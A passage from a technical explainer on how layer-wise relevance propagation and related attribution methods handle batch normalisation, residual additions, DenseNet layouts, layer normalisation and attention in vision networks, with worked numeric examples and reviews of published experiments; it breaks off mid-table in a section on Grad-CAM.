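Two networks can compute the same score for every image and still have different LRP maps. LRP works layer by layer, so its result depends on how the network is divided into layers. In practice, batch normalisation causes most of the problems, and it is easy to remove from a ResNet but hard to remove from a DenseNet.

### Implementation invariance

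An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives the same map for any two networks that have the same output for every input. Gradient × input and IG meet this condition because equal functions have equal derivatives.

An LRP map generally depends on how the network is divided into layers, so two networks that compute the same function can get different maps. *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, a guide to the PyTorch LRP library Zennit, points out that under some rules two consecutive linear layers give a different map from a single layer whose weights are their product. The exception is LRP-0 with biases in its denominators, which equals gradient × input on a ReLU network and so can't depend on how the layers are divided. The rules that people choose for their smoother maps don't have this invariance.

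A convolution followed by batch normalisation is the most common case of two linear layers in a row. During training, the normalisation depends on the other images in the batch, but at test time it multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a convolution's output of 2, and the normalisation multiplies this output by −1 and adds 3. The result is 1, and its relevance is also 1.

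The simplest treatment, used by Otsuki and colleagues, passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged. The z⁺ rule then gives all of it to the first input, because only that input contributes positively to the convolution. But the multiplication by −1 has reversed the two inputs' effects. If we combine both steps into one layer, the contributions become −3 and 1, with a bias of 3, and the z⁺ rule gives all the relevance to the second input.

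| Treatment of the normalisation | Rule for the convolution | First input | Second input | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance passes straight through | LRP-0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | none |
| Separate layer with LRP-0 | LRP-0 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Combined with the convolution | LRP-0 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Relevance passes straight through | z⁺ | 1 | 0 | none |
| Separate layer with LRP-0 | z⁺ | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Combined with the convolution | z⁺ | 0 | 1 | none |

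Every row sums to 1, so a conservation test can't distinguish them. LRP-0 gives the same result whether the normalisation is separate or combined, and is wrong only when relevance skips the normalisation. The z⁺ rule gives a different result in each case. The combined version seems most likely to be right here, because increasing the first input's contribution lowers the output and increasing the second's raises it.

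A positive scale does less harm because it multiplies all the contributions to a channel by the same number, which cancels in the fractions of the z⁺ rule and LRP-γ when the bias is left out. Combining the layers then changes only the channels with a negative scale, compared with passing relevance straight through the normalisation. If the denominator includes the bias, other channels change too, because the normalisation's constant absorbs part of the relevance.

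### Folding batch normalisation into a convolution

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) studies canonization, which rewrites a network into an equivalent one without layers that LRP handles badly. For most networks this means folding each batch normalisation into a neighbouring convolution.

Let one channel of a convolution compute w·x + b. Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean m, divides by a stored standard deviation d, multiplies by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift c. If we write s for g/d, the two steps together compute

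s(w·x + b − m) + c = (s·w)·x + s(b − m) + c.

A convolution with weights w and bias b, followed by a normalisation layer that subtracts m, multiplies by s and adds c, can be rewritten as a single convolution with weights s·w and bias s(b − m) + c. The rewritten network gives the same output without the normalisation layer.

In a ResNet, a batch normalisation directly follows every convolution, including those on projection shortcuts, so folding removes all of them. The values that reach each merge point stay the same, so a rule still divides relevance between the shortcut and the main branch in the same way. Folding changes only what happens to each share inside its branch. It also doesn't change strides, and Pahde and colleagues' maps of ResNet-50 still have the checkerboard pattern that strided shortcuts cause.

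Some networks normalise after the ReLU, just before the next convolution. The normalisation then has to go forward into that convolution:

w·(s(x − m) + c) + b = (s·w)·x + w·(c − s·m) + b.

Zero padding complicates this because the original network adds its border of zeros after the normalisation, so the padded positions never receive the constant c − s·m. Pahde and colleagues give the example of a normalisation that adds 1, followed by a 2×2 convolution whose weights are all 1. The constant adds 4 to outputs in the interior, 2 along the edges and 1 in the corners. A single bias per channel cannot reproduce these differences, so the rewritten layer needs a bias for each position in each channel.

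Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, had already worked out folding for both orders. They tested it against skipping the normalisation, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Judging the maps by eye, they preferred folding for convolutional networks. For fully connected networks with batch normalisation, neither method gave usable maps. Both highlighted the whole centre of the image, although the networks classified over 97% of the digits correctly.

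### Why DenseNets are harder

In a DenseNet, each channel of a concatenated signal comes from exactly one earlier layer, so LRP returns all of the channel's relevance to that layer and needs no rule for dividing it. A layer whose output feeds several later layers is an ordinary fork.

The normalisation in a DenseNet is difficult to fold into a convolution because of its position. Each layer normalises the concatenated channels, then applies a ReLU and then a convolution. Suppose an early convolution feeds three later layers, whose normalisations multiply its output by 2, −1 and 0.5. Folding these normalisations backward into the early convolution would require it to have three different sets of weights. Folding each one forward into the next convolution fails because the ReLU comes between them.

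Pahde and colleagues solve this by swapping the normalisation and the ReLU. They replace the ReLU with a new function T, chosen so that

ReLU(s(x − m) + c) = s(T(x) − m) + c.

We can find T from the point where the normalised value is zero, which is

z = m − c/s.

If the scale s is positive, T(x) is the larger of x and z. When x is above z, the normalised value is positive and the original ReLU passes it on unchanged, so T(x) has to equal x. When x is below z, the ReLU outputs zero, and T(x) = z gives the same result. If s is negative, the normalised value is positive when x is below z, so T(x) is the smaller of x and z.

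For negative scales, the paper gives a different condition, x < −z, which can't be right in general. With s = −1, m = 0 and c = 3, as in the earlier example, z is 3. An input of 2 has a normalised value of 1, which the ReLU passes on. The correct condition holds because 2 < 3, so T(2) = 2 and the result is again 1. The printed condition fails because 2 is not below −3, so T(2) = 3 and the result is 0. The two conditions match for every input only if z is zero. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, and anyone who implements the swap can catch it by comparing the network's outputs before and after.

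After the swap, the normalisation is directly before the convolution and folds forward into it. Pahde and colleagues do the same at the end of the network, where average pooling comes between the ReLU and the final linear layer. The normalisation after the first convolution folds backward into that convolution, as in a ResNet.

The rewritten DenseNet has the same outputs but treats inactive features differently. In the example, an input of 5 has a normalised value of −2, so the original ReLU outputs zero and the feature contributes nothing. In the rewritten network, T(5) = 3. If the next convolution has a weight of −2, folding changes it to 2, and the feature contributes 6. A bias of −6 cancels this in the forward pass, but the z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions, so it can give relevance to a feature that was inactive in the original network. A program could block relevance at these features,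 but it would lose the relevance they had received.

### What canonization changed in experiments

Pahde and colleagues measured the effect on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using up to 640 images per class. They compared maps of the original and canonized versions of VGG-16, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, which combines residual blocks with small gates that rescale the channels. In the supplementary material, they add larger versions of these networks, including ResNet-50, and repeat the tests on Pascal VOC, whose images often contain several objects.

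They used three combinations of LRP rules:

- LRP-ε+ applies the z⁺ rule to convolutions and LRP-ε to fully connected layers.
- LRP-α2β1 also applies LRP-ε to fully connected layers, but uses LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = −1 for convolutions.
- Excitation Backprop applies the z⁺ rule throughout.

They measured faithfulness by blurring regions of the image in order of relevance and averaging the fall in the class score. They measured localization as the share of relevance inside the object's bounding box. Sparseness measures how concentrated a map is, and sensitivity measures how much it changes when the image changes slightly. The next table gives their ImageNet results for LRP-ε+ before and after canonization. Higher scores are better except for sensitivity.

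| Network | Faithfulness | Relevance inside the box | Sparseness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.15 → 0.18 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.19 |

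DenseNet-121 improved the most. Its faithfulness rose under all three combinations, from 0.15 to 0.31 for Excitation Backprop, and its maps became much more stable. Its sparseness fell slightly, which Pahde and colleagues don't regard as a loss. The original network's maps concentrated on small groups of pixels, and the low faithfulness scores suggest that these pixels had little effect on the network's output.

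The case for canonization is weaker in ResNets. On ResNet-18, faithfulness stayed the same to two decimals under every combination. On ResNet-50, it improved only for Excitation Backprop, from 0.24 to 0.36. Canonization put more relevance on the object in both networks, but that is an advantage only if the network relies on the object. ImageNet objects also tend to be in the centre, so any map that favours the centre scores well. The gain persisted on Pascal VOC, which doesn't have this bias. There, the share of relevance on the object rose from 0.35 to 0.39 for ResNet-50 with LRP-ε+.

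Canonization can also make maps worse. On EfficientNet-B0, combining it with LRP-α2β1 reduced faithfulness from 0.29 to 0.20 and the share of relevance inside the box from 0.79 to 0.73. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this combination suits EfficientNets poorly. They describe it as the only exception to better localization, but in their results the share for Excitation Backprop also fell, from 0.79 to 0.72. Only the decline for LRP-α2β1 recurred on Pascal VOC, where Excitation Backprop improved from 0.26 to 0.37.

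Canonization doesn't make a map more specific to its class either. Pahde and colleagues also measured how similar each map was to the map for a random other class. Excitation Backprop scored 1.00 on VGG-16 and 0.97 on ResNet-18, both before and after canonization. Sixt and colleagues' argument about the z⁺ rule implies this result, because folding changes the matrices in the backward pass but leaves them without negative entries. On DenseNet-121, the similarity for LRP-ε+ rose from 0.39 to 0.48. Pahde and colleagues attribute such rises to maps that focus more on the object, whichever class they explain.

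A further test used a Relation Network, which answers questions about computer-generated scenes. Its image branch normalises after the ReLU, so each normalisation is folded into the next layer. For the last normalisation, that layer also receives the question and the objects' coordinates, so only its weights for image features may change. Faithfulness changed by at most 0.01. Pahde and colleagues measured localization by taking as many top-scoring pixels as the relevant objects cover and calculating the fraction that fell on those objects. On complex questions, this fraction rose from 0.54 to 0.63 for a combination of LRP rules designed for the network, but fell from 0.66 to 0.62 for Excitation Backprop.

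LRP settings chosen for a network may not suit its canonized version, and vice versa. Pahde and colleagues tried six values of γ in each of four groups of layers in VGG-13, with and without canonization, which makes 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 configurations. In the early layers, the value of γ that gave the most faithful maps depended heavily on whether they had canonized the network.

### Additions that LRP software cannot see

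The way a programmer writes a network can change its LRP map even when the layers are mathematically the same. PyTorch programs build networks from modules, which are objects such as a convolution or a ReLU, and many LRP tools attach their rules to these modules. A residual addition is often written as a plus sign in the code between modules, so the tool has no module to attach a rule to.

When a network adds two branches with a plain plus sign, PyTorch's usual backward step copies the incoming quantity to both. In Zennit, that quantity is relevance, so in the two-pixel network the shortcut and the main branch would each receive 4 instead of 3 and 1. The normalised map is then the same as under the symmetric split, even though the user didn't choose that rule.

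For PyTorch's standard ResNets, Zennit provides a canonizer, which temporarily rewrites the network by folding the batch normalisations and replacing each residual addition with an explicit Sum module. Zennit's built-in LRP combinations then divide relevance among the module's inputs in proportion to their signed values. Pahde and colleagues used Zennit and mention that networks with skip connections need this extra step, but they don't say whether their runs without canonization included it. If those runs left it out, part of the effect they measured in ResNets comes from the additions rather than the normalisation.

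Captum, a more general attribution library for PyTorch, also attaches LRP rules to modules. Captum has a module for additions, but the user has to build it into the network. The two libraries handle everything else differently.

| Part of the network | Zennit | Captum |
|---|---|---|
| Residual addition | Sum module, inserted automatically in standard ResNets | Addition module, inserted by the user |
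| Batch normalisation | Folded by a canonizer | Separate layer with LRP-ε |
| Default for convolutions | Set by the chosen combination | LRP-ε |
| Module without a rule | Ordinary gradient | Error message |

With Captum's defaults, the user doesn't need to fold the normalisation layers, because LRP-ε with a tiny ε behaves like LRP-0, which gives the same map with or without folding. The drawback is that the map of a ReLU network is then close to gradient × input. Switching the convolutions to the z⁺ rule and leaving the normalisation alone gives the result shown in the row (−2, 0) of the first table in this section.

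The error message is safer than Zennit's silent use of the gradient, but it doesn't protect against missed additions, because Captum checks only modules. Captum's option to return the difference between the output and the sum of the scores is a better safeguard. Doubled relevance would show up in that difference, although ε and the biases also contribute to it. According to Captum's documentation, the scores sum to 1, but the code multiplies them by the output before returning them.

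Zennit's folding can change what the network computes. Zennit merges a convolution with a batch normalisation if they are next to each other in the list of modules, which follows the order in which the programmer defined them. If a ReLU between them is a plain function instead of a module, it isn't in the list, so Zennit merges the two anyway. Suppose the convolution outputs −1 and the normalisation multiplies by 2 and adds 3. The original network turns −1 into 0 and then into 3, but the merged layer computes 2 × (−1) + 3 = 1, so the map explains a different network. Zennit's documentation lists ready-made canonizers for VGG and ResNet but none for DenseNet or the thresholded ReLU, so DenseNet users have to supply their own.

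### Working from the gradient or the computation graph

Bassi and colleagues avoid most of these problems with a version of LRP-ε called LRP-Flex. Like the hooks of Samek and colleagues, it passes back relevance per unit of activation, so plain additions need no special treatment. The ordinary gradient of a batch normalisation also handles this quantity correctly. The program changes the backward pass only at each ReLU, where it multiplies by a/(a + ε) for an output a. At the end it multiplies the result by the pixel values. Their earlier implementation needed separate code for each architecture and had grown to about 4,000 lines, roughly ten times the length of LRP-Flex. LRP-Flex requires ReLUs in all hidden layers, and other LRP rules need extra code in the layers where they apply.

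LRP-Flex has to store the output of every ReLU, so Bassi and colleagues warn against using one ReLU module more than once. PyTorch's standard ResNet reuses one in every block. If a ReLU outputs 2 on its first use and 0 on its second, the program may keep only the 0. With ε = 0.01, it then multiplies by 0 on the way back through the first use, instead of by 2/2.01 ≈ 0.995. Defining a separate module for each use avoids this problem. Captum gives the same warning for DeepLIFT.

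In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) attach rules to single operations in the computation graph instead of to modules. PyTorch keeps this graph to calculate gradients, and every plus sign appears in it. LRP needs the operands of an addition to divide relevance, but PyTorch doesn't store them because the addition's gradient doesn't depend on them.

Their program, DynamicLRP, therefore postpones the division. It searches along the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recalculate the operands, then divides the relevance and brings it forward to the point the search has reached. Residual connections need special handling because two searches can end up waiting for each other. With rules for 47 operations, the program covered 99.92% of the 31,465 graph nodes in 15 architectures. LXT, a library for transformers, requires users to replace each residual addition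 in the source code with a special function.

LRP isn't implementation invariant even when it takes every operation into account. Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing relevance at an addition in proportion to absolute value, as Otsuki and colleagues do, but the result then depends on the order of the additions. For example, if the sum of 4, −1 and 3 has relevance 6, the 4 receives 2.4 when 4 and −1 are added first, and 4 when −1 and 3 are added first.

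| Order of addition | Split by absolute value | Signed split |
|---|---|---|
| (4 − 1) + 3 | 2.4, 0.6, 3 | 4, −1, 3 |
| 4 + (−1 + 3) | 4, 0.5, 1.5 | 4, −1, 3 |

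## How do the methods cope with gates, attention and layer normalisation?

Vision transformers and some convolutional networks add signals, multiply one signal by another, and divide a signal by a statistic computed from it. The proof that LRP-0 equals gradient × input doesn't cover the multiplication and division, and in networks that use these operations, gradient × input no longer sums to the output, even without biases.

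### Credit for a product

Suppose a gate of 0.5 scales a value of 4, so the output is 2. The derivative is 4 with respect to the gate and 0.5 with respect to the value. Gradient × input therefore attributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the gate and 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the value, for a total of 4, which is twice the output. Each factor receives the full output as its attribution because setting either one to zero would remove all of it.

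IG with a baseline of zero raises both factors together. At a point α on the line from the baseline to the input, the derivative with respect to the gate is 4α, which averages 2, so the gate gets 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the value also gets 1.

The LRP formula divides relevance among the terms of a sum, so it doesn't apply to a product, and the user has to choose a rule for dividing relevance among the factors.

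| Method | Gate | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| IG from zero | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LRP with a fixed gate | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| LRP with equal shares | 1 | 1 | 2 |

One rule holds the gate fixed and treats it as an ordinary weight. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates, where this rule outperformed gradient × input. However, the rule gives no relevance to a part of the image that affects the output only through the gate.

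Some activation functions are also gates. SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid σ(z), and GELU has the same form with the normal cumulative distribution function in place of σ. For SiLU, the ratio f(z)/z that LRP-0 uses is σ(z), so LRP-0 in effect treats the gate as a constant. The slope of SiLU is σ(z) + z·σ′(z), where the second term arises because the gate changes with z. At z = 2, the ratio is 0.88 and the slope is 1.09.

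### Squeeze-and-excitation gates

EfficientNets have an explicit gate called a squeeze-and-excitation module in the main branch of their blocks. It averages each channel over the whole feature map, passes the averages through two small fully connected layers and a sigmoid, and multiplies each channel by its resulting factor between 0 and 1.

If the gate's factors are treated as fixed, the module only rescales channels, so relevance stays at the position where it arrived. When relevance is split equally instead, half of it goes to the gate and returns through the averaging step, which spreads it over the whole feature map. This spread is correct in that the whole image influences the gate, but it helps little in locating the evidence.

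In a sigmoid gate, the gradient passed back to the sigmoid's input is multiplied by the sigmoid's derivative, so gradient × input doesn't simply double the credit. If the sigmoid's input is z and the gated value is 4, that input is credited with z·σ′(z)·4.

| Sigmoid input z | Gate | Output | Credit through the gate | Credit through the value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 3.52 | 0.84 | 3.52 | 4.36 |
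| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.48 | −0.84 | 0.48 | −0.36 |

In the last row, the total is negative although the output is positive. IG stays complete, but it attributes to the gate only the effect of its change from the baseline, where a sigmoid with no bias already outputs 0.5.

### Why layer normalisation removes the main branch's total

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. Each of its blocks contains two residual additions. In the first, the main branch applies layer normalisation and then attention, which exchanges information between tokens. In the second, it applies layer normalisation and then a small fully connected network to each token separately.

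Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's channels and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore ε, doubling the token doubles the numerator and the denominator, so y stays the same. The whole main branch F then has the same output for every positive multiple of its input, F(αx) = F(x). Differentiating with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives

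x₁·∂F/∂x₁ + … + xₙ·∂F/∂xₙ = 0.

The gradient × input scores passed back through the main branch therefore sum to zero. At the merge point, the shortcut receives a score of u·g and the main branch receives v·g, as in any residual network. But v·g is lost in the backward pass through the normalisation, so the scores at the block's input sum to only u·g.

For example, the token (3, 3, 1, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so its normalised version is (1, 1, −1, −1). If the main branch outputs the first normalised channel, 1, and the shortcut adds the first original channel, 3, the output is 4.

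| Route | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Main branch, ordinary gradient | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main branch, fixed standard deviation | 2.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

With the ordinary gradient, the main branch still affects individual scores, but only by adding to some channels what it takes from others.

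Ali and colleagues prove the version with ε, in which the total after the backward step is the total before it multiplied by

1 − Var(x)/(ε + Var(x)).

For a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, this factor is about 1/100,000. They call the effect a relevance collapse.

A standard vision transformer also has a layer normalisation after its last block, with no shortcut around it, so the total is already close to zero at the output of that block. Going backwards from there, each residual addition subtracts the credit v·g of its main branch from the total. The total at the first tokens is therefore minus the sum of the credits of all the main branches, which is negative if the branches mostly raise the class score. This may explain why the sum of the gradient × input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output in a transformer that classified handwritten digits, a result that surprised Ali and colleagues.

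These totals are for tokens. When credit is traced from the tokens back to the pixels, part of it goes to biases and to the position embeddings, which are learned vectors that encode each patch's location in the image.

IG is complete here as well, but it may need many steps. If the line starts from a token of zeros, the main branch's output in the example is α/√(α² + 10⁻⁵), which reaches 95% of its final value in the first 1% of the line. With 100 evenly spaced points from α = 0.01 to 1, the main branch's scores sum to about 0.11 instead of 1, an error that the usual completeness check would reveal. A line between two images should need fewer steps, because position embeddings and biases usually keep the tokens of a black image away from zero.

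### Fixing the attention weights

Attention replaces each token by a weighted average of all the tokens. Leaving out a matrix that we can treat as a separate linear layer, the new token at position j is

yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ, with pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(qₖⱼ).

The softmax turns the scores q into weights p. Each score qᵢⱼ is a product of token i and token j with learned matrices between them, so a token both influences the weights and supplies a value to be averaged.

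Multiplying every token by α multiplies the values by α and the scores by α². Differentiating at α = 1 gives the total of the gradient × input scores,

Σⱼ (yⱼ + 2·Covⱼ(q, x))·gⱼ,

where gⱼ is the gradient at yⱼ and Covⱼ is the covariance of scores and tokens under the weights pᵢⱼ. Ali and colleagues state this equation for centred tokens and scores, although the rescaling argument doesn't need that assumption. The covariance term breaks conservation.

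Suppose two single-channel tokens have values 4 and 2 and attention scores 2.20 and 1.10. Their attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3.5. The weighted covariance between the values and attention scores is 0.41, and the gradient × input attributions sum to the output plus twice this covariance, or 4.32.

Ali and colleagues repair both operations by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a linear layer with the relevance rule

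R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) · R(yⱼ).

In the example, the tokens get 3 and 0.5. Layer normalisation also becomes linear, because it subtracts a mean and multiplies by a constant, and the constant cancels from the relevance rule. A programmer only has to mark these quantities as detached, so that no gradient passes through them, and then run gradient × input. This produces the signed proportional split at every residual addition.

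The repair assigns nothing to a token for directing attention. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, also propagates relevance through the softmax. A linear approximation of the softmax shows what such a step involves. If the weights for one output token have relevances rᵢ, the scores get

R(qᵢ) = qᵢ · (rᵢ − pᵢ · Σₖ rₖ).

If the weights and values share relevance equally, the weights in the example get 1.5 and 0.25. The formula then gives 0.41 to the first score and −0.21 to the second, which is negative because more attention to the smaller token would lower the output. Together, the scores get only 0.21 of the 1.75 that reached the softmax. Scores of zero would still produce weights of 0.5 each, so much of the output doesn't depend on the scores and behaves like a bias.

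### What the repair changed in experiments

Ali and colleagues tested each half of the repair separately, mostly on text. Starting from an empty input, they added tokens in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. They ran the same test on graph transformers by adding nodes, which were atoms of a molecule or small patches of a digit.

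| Dataset | Gradient × input | Attention weights fixed | Standard deviation fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Hate speech in tweets | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| BACE molecules | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST digits | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

Most of the gain comes from fixing the normalisation. Fixing only the attention weights made two of these results slightly worse. This fits the algebra, since the attention branch's total still disappears if the gradient passes through an ordinary layer normalisation afterwards. With both fixed, the scores summed to almost the full output, and Ali and colleagues attribute the small remaining gaps to biases.

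The digits are the only images in the table, and the gain there was 0.006. Stronger evidence for images comes from ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional residual network with layer normalisation and GELU. Gibaru and Nyiri ran LRP-0 on it, holding the standard deviations fixed and using the ratio f(z)/z at each GELU. They blurred patches of 200 photographs, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two curves. LRP-0 scored 0.216 and gradient × input 0.063, and the two maps had a rank correlation of only 0.12. The two methods treat both GELU and normalisation differently, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters more.

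The z⁺ rule can lose relevance in the same network. ConvNeXt has no ReLU after its additions, so the shortcut and the main branch can both be negative, which leaves the rule no positive operand to pass relevance to. In the median photograph, it lost 45% of the output this way. Gibaru and Nyiri restored conservation by dividing relevance among the negative contributions whenever no positive one exists. This version also scored 0.216. Their best rule, at 0.249, passes a larger share of relevance to positive contributions at neurons that are more active relative to their layer. Vision transformers also lack a ReLU after their additions, so the z⁺ rule needs the same fallback there.

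### Balancing attention against the shortcut

LibraGrad changes the gradient flow of a transformer to restore the completeness that full gradients have in ReLU networks. In the examples above, the scores sum to 4 for a product with an output of 2, and to 0 for a layer normalisation with an output of 1. Multiplying the two gradients of the product by factors that sum to 1 corrects its total. Factors of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same scores as IG from zero, and factors of 0 and 1 are equivalent to holding the gate constant. For layer normalisation, holding the standard deviation constant corrects the total.

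Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, instead estimate how much each path influenced the output. Their method, GradSkip, computes one pair of shares for each block. Let Oˡ be the tokens after block l and gˡ the gradient there. The share of the attention path is

β = Σ|gˡ·Oˡ| / (Σ|gˡ·Oˡ| + Σ|gˡ·Oˡ⁻¹|),

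where the products are element by element and the sums run over all patches and channels. The shortcut gets 1 − β. Relevance then passes to the previous block by

Rˡ⁻¹ = β·WᵀRˡ + (1 − β)·Rˡ.

The matrix W contains the attention weights multiplied by the sizes of the token vectors, with each row scaled to sum to 1. The relevance that takes the shortcut stays on its patch, and the rest moves according to W. GradSkip sets the total relevance to 1 at the start and keeps it there, so the scores add up to 1 rather than to the class score. The scores are never negative because the starting relevance uses absolute values.

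A transformer block runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and W combines them with unequal weights. Half of a head's weight depends on the gradients at the tokens it attends to. The other half depends on how concentrated its attention is, as measured by the Gini coefficient. The gradient half is zero for any head whose gradient measure is below a quarter of the largest in its layer.

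The printed formula for β doesn't separate the two paths properly, because the output of a block already includes its shortcut. Suppose a token has one channel, the shortcut contributes 3 and the attention path adds 1. The formula gives the attention path 4/(4 + 3) = 57%, although it supplied only a quarter of the sum. If the attention path adds nothing, β is 50%, as in the symmetric split, but Buratti and colleagues want blocks that leave their input unchanged to contribute little to the explanation.

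GradSkip also multiplies each layer's gradients by a factor that brings them to a common size. Buratti and colleagues say this promotes the completeness that LibraGrad aims for, but the later steps use only ratios within a layer, so the factor cancels. GradSkip also leaves out the extra class token that a standard vision transformer uses to classify the image. After the last block, the other tokens no longer affect the output, so their gradients are zero and the starting relevance would be 0/0. The program presumably records the tokens at an earlier point. Buratti and colleagues plan to release the code after publication.

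GradSkip nevertheless achieved strong results in tests on 5,000 ImageNet images. The insertion–deletion score measures how quickly the class score rises as pixels are inserted in order of relevance, and how quickly it falls as they are deleted. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring point is on the object. MUTEX, the closest competitor, builds masks from the attention matrices and runs the network on the masked images.

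| Method on ViT-Base | Insertion–deletion, mean fill | Pointing game | Billions of operations per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.868 | 69 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.861 | 1,003 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.484 | 67 |
| Ali and colleagues, both fixed | 0.26 | 0.582 | 67 |

GradSkip had a larger lead in segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. On SegFormer, a transformer without a class token, its maps had a mean overlap of 0.371 with the true regions, compared with 0.241 for MUTEX, 0.163 for AttnLRP and 0.118 for Ali and colleagues' method.

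AttnLRP and the simpler repair each do better on some of these measures, so the comparison gives no clear reason to propagate through the softmax. It also leaves out plain gradient × input, so we can't tell from it whether either method improves on gradient × input in vision transformers.

The results support GradSkip's head weighting more than its treatment of the shortcut. Without the threshold on gradients, the insertion–deletion score fell from 0.45 to 0.37. With only the Gini coefficient it was 0.33, and with only the gradients it was 0.35. All three alternatives scored below MUTEX. Buratti and colleagues never replaced β with a fixed share, so their results don't show how much the shortcut formula contributed. They also chose these settings on the ImageNet validation set, which also supplied the test images.

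### Hard routing

Mixture-of-experts transformers replace the fully connected network in a block with several alternatives, called experts. With hard routing, a router scores the experts for each token, and the network uses only the one with the highest score. Where two experts tie for the highest score, a tiny change in the input can switch experts and make the output jump, so the gradient is undefined there.

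Gibaru and Nyiri propose keeping every possible answer at such a tie. They use Filippov's theory of discontinuous equations, which replaces the value at a jump with the values the function approaches from each side and all mixtures of them. For relevance, one computes a map for each choice of expert and keeps these maps and all their mixtures.

If a router is tied at input z = 1 between two experts that compute z + 1 and 2z − 1, the experts output 2 and 1.

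| Choice | Relevance of the input | Relevance of the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, LRP-0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second expert, LRP-0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Equal mixture | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The input's relevance is then the interval from 1 to 2, and the relevance in each map in the set sums to that map's own output. Exact ties are rare for typical routing scores, but near a tie, comparing the two maps shows how much the explanation would change if the router switched.

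Except at a tie between experts, the gradient is well defined but leaves out the router's effect. A small change in the routing scores doesn't alter the choice of expert, so a region that determined the choice gets no credit for it. Gibaru and Nyiri mention a variant that multiplies the chosen expert's output by its routing probability. Gradients can then reach the router, but gradient × input counts the new product once through the expert and again through the probability. They leave testing their method on a mixture of experts to future work.

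## Which methods need no rule for the shortcut at all?

The methods described so far pass credit back through every block of a network, so each has to handle shortcuts. Two groups of popular methods avoid this. Class activation methods such as Grad-CAM usually stop at a late layer, after the last shortcut. Perturbation methods such as RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP only alter the image and observe the output. Both groups score regions rather than single pixels, and perturbation methods also take much longer.

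### Grad-CAM at the last layer

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) scores parts of the image using the features in one convolutional layer, usually the last. The calculation has four steps.

1. Run the network and store the layer's feature maps. Let Aₖ(i) be the value of channel k at position i.
2. Calculate the gradient of the class score y, before the softmax, with respect to each of these values.
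3. Average the gradient over the map's Z positions, which gives each channel a single weight, αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i).
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights, set negative totals to zero and enlarge the result to the size of the image. Before the enlargement, the map is L(i) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(i)).

A ResNet averages each channel of its last feature map and passes the averages to one linear layer, so its class score is

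y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) · Σᵢ Aₖ(i) + b.

The derivative with respect to Aₖ(i) is wₖ/Z at every position, so αₖ = wₖ/Z. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as class activation mapping (CAM), apart from the factor 1/Z. CAM is an older method that uses the linear layer's weights directly and works only on networks with this ending. Selvaraju and colleagues prove this and note that the factor disappears when the map is normalised for display.

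The factor matters for completeness. If we leave out the final ReLU and add up the map, we get

Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ/Z) · Aₖ(i) = y − b.

For example, suppose a feature map has four positions and two channels, and both channels average 2. With channel weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the class score is 4 − 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
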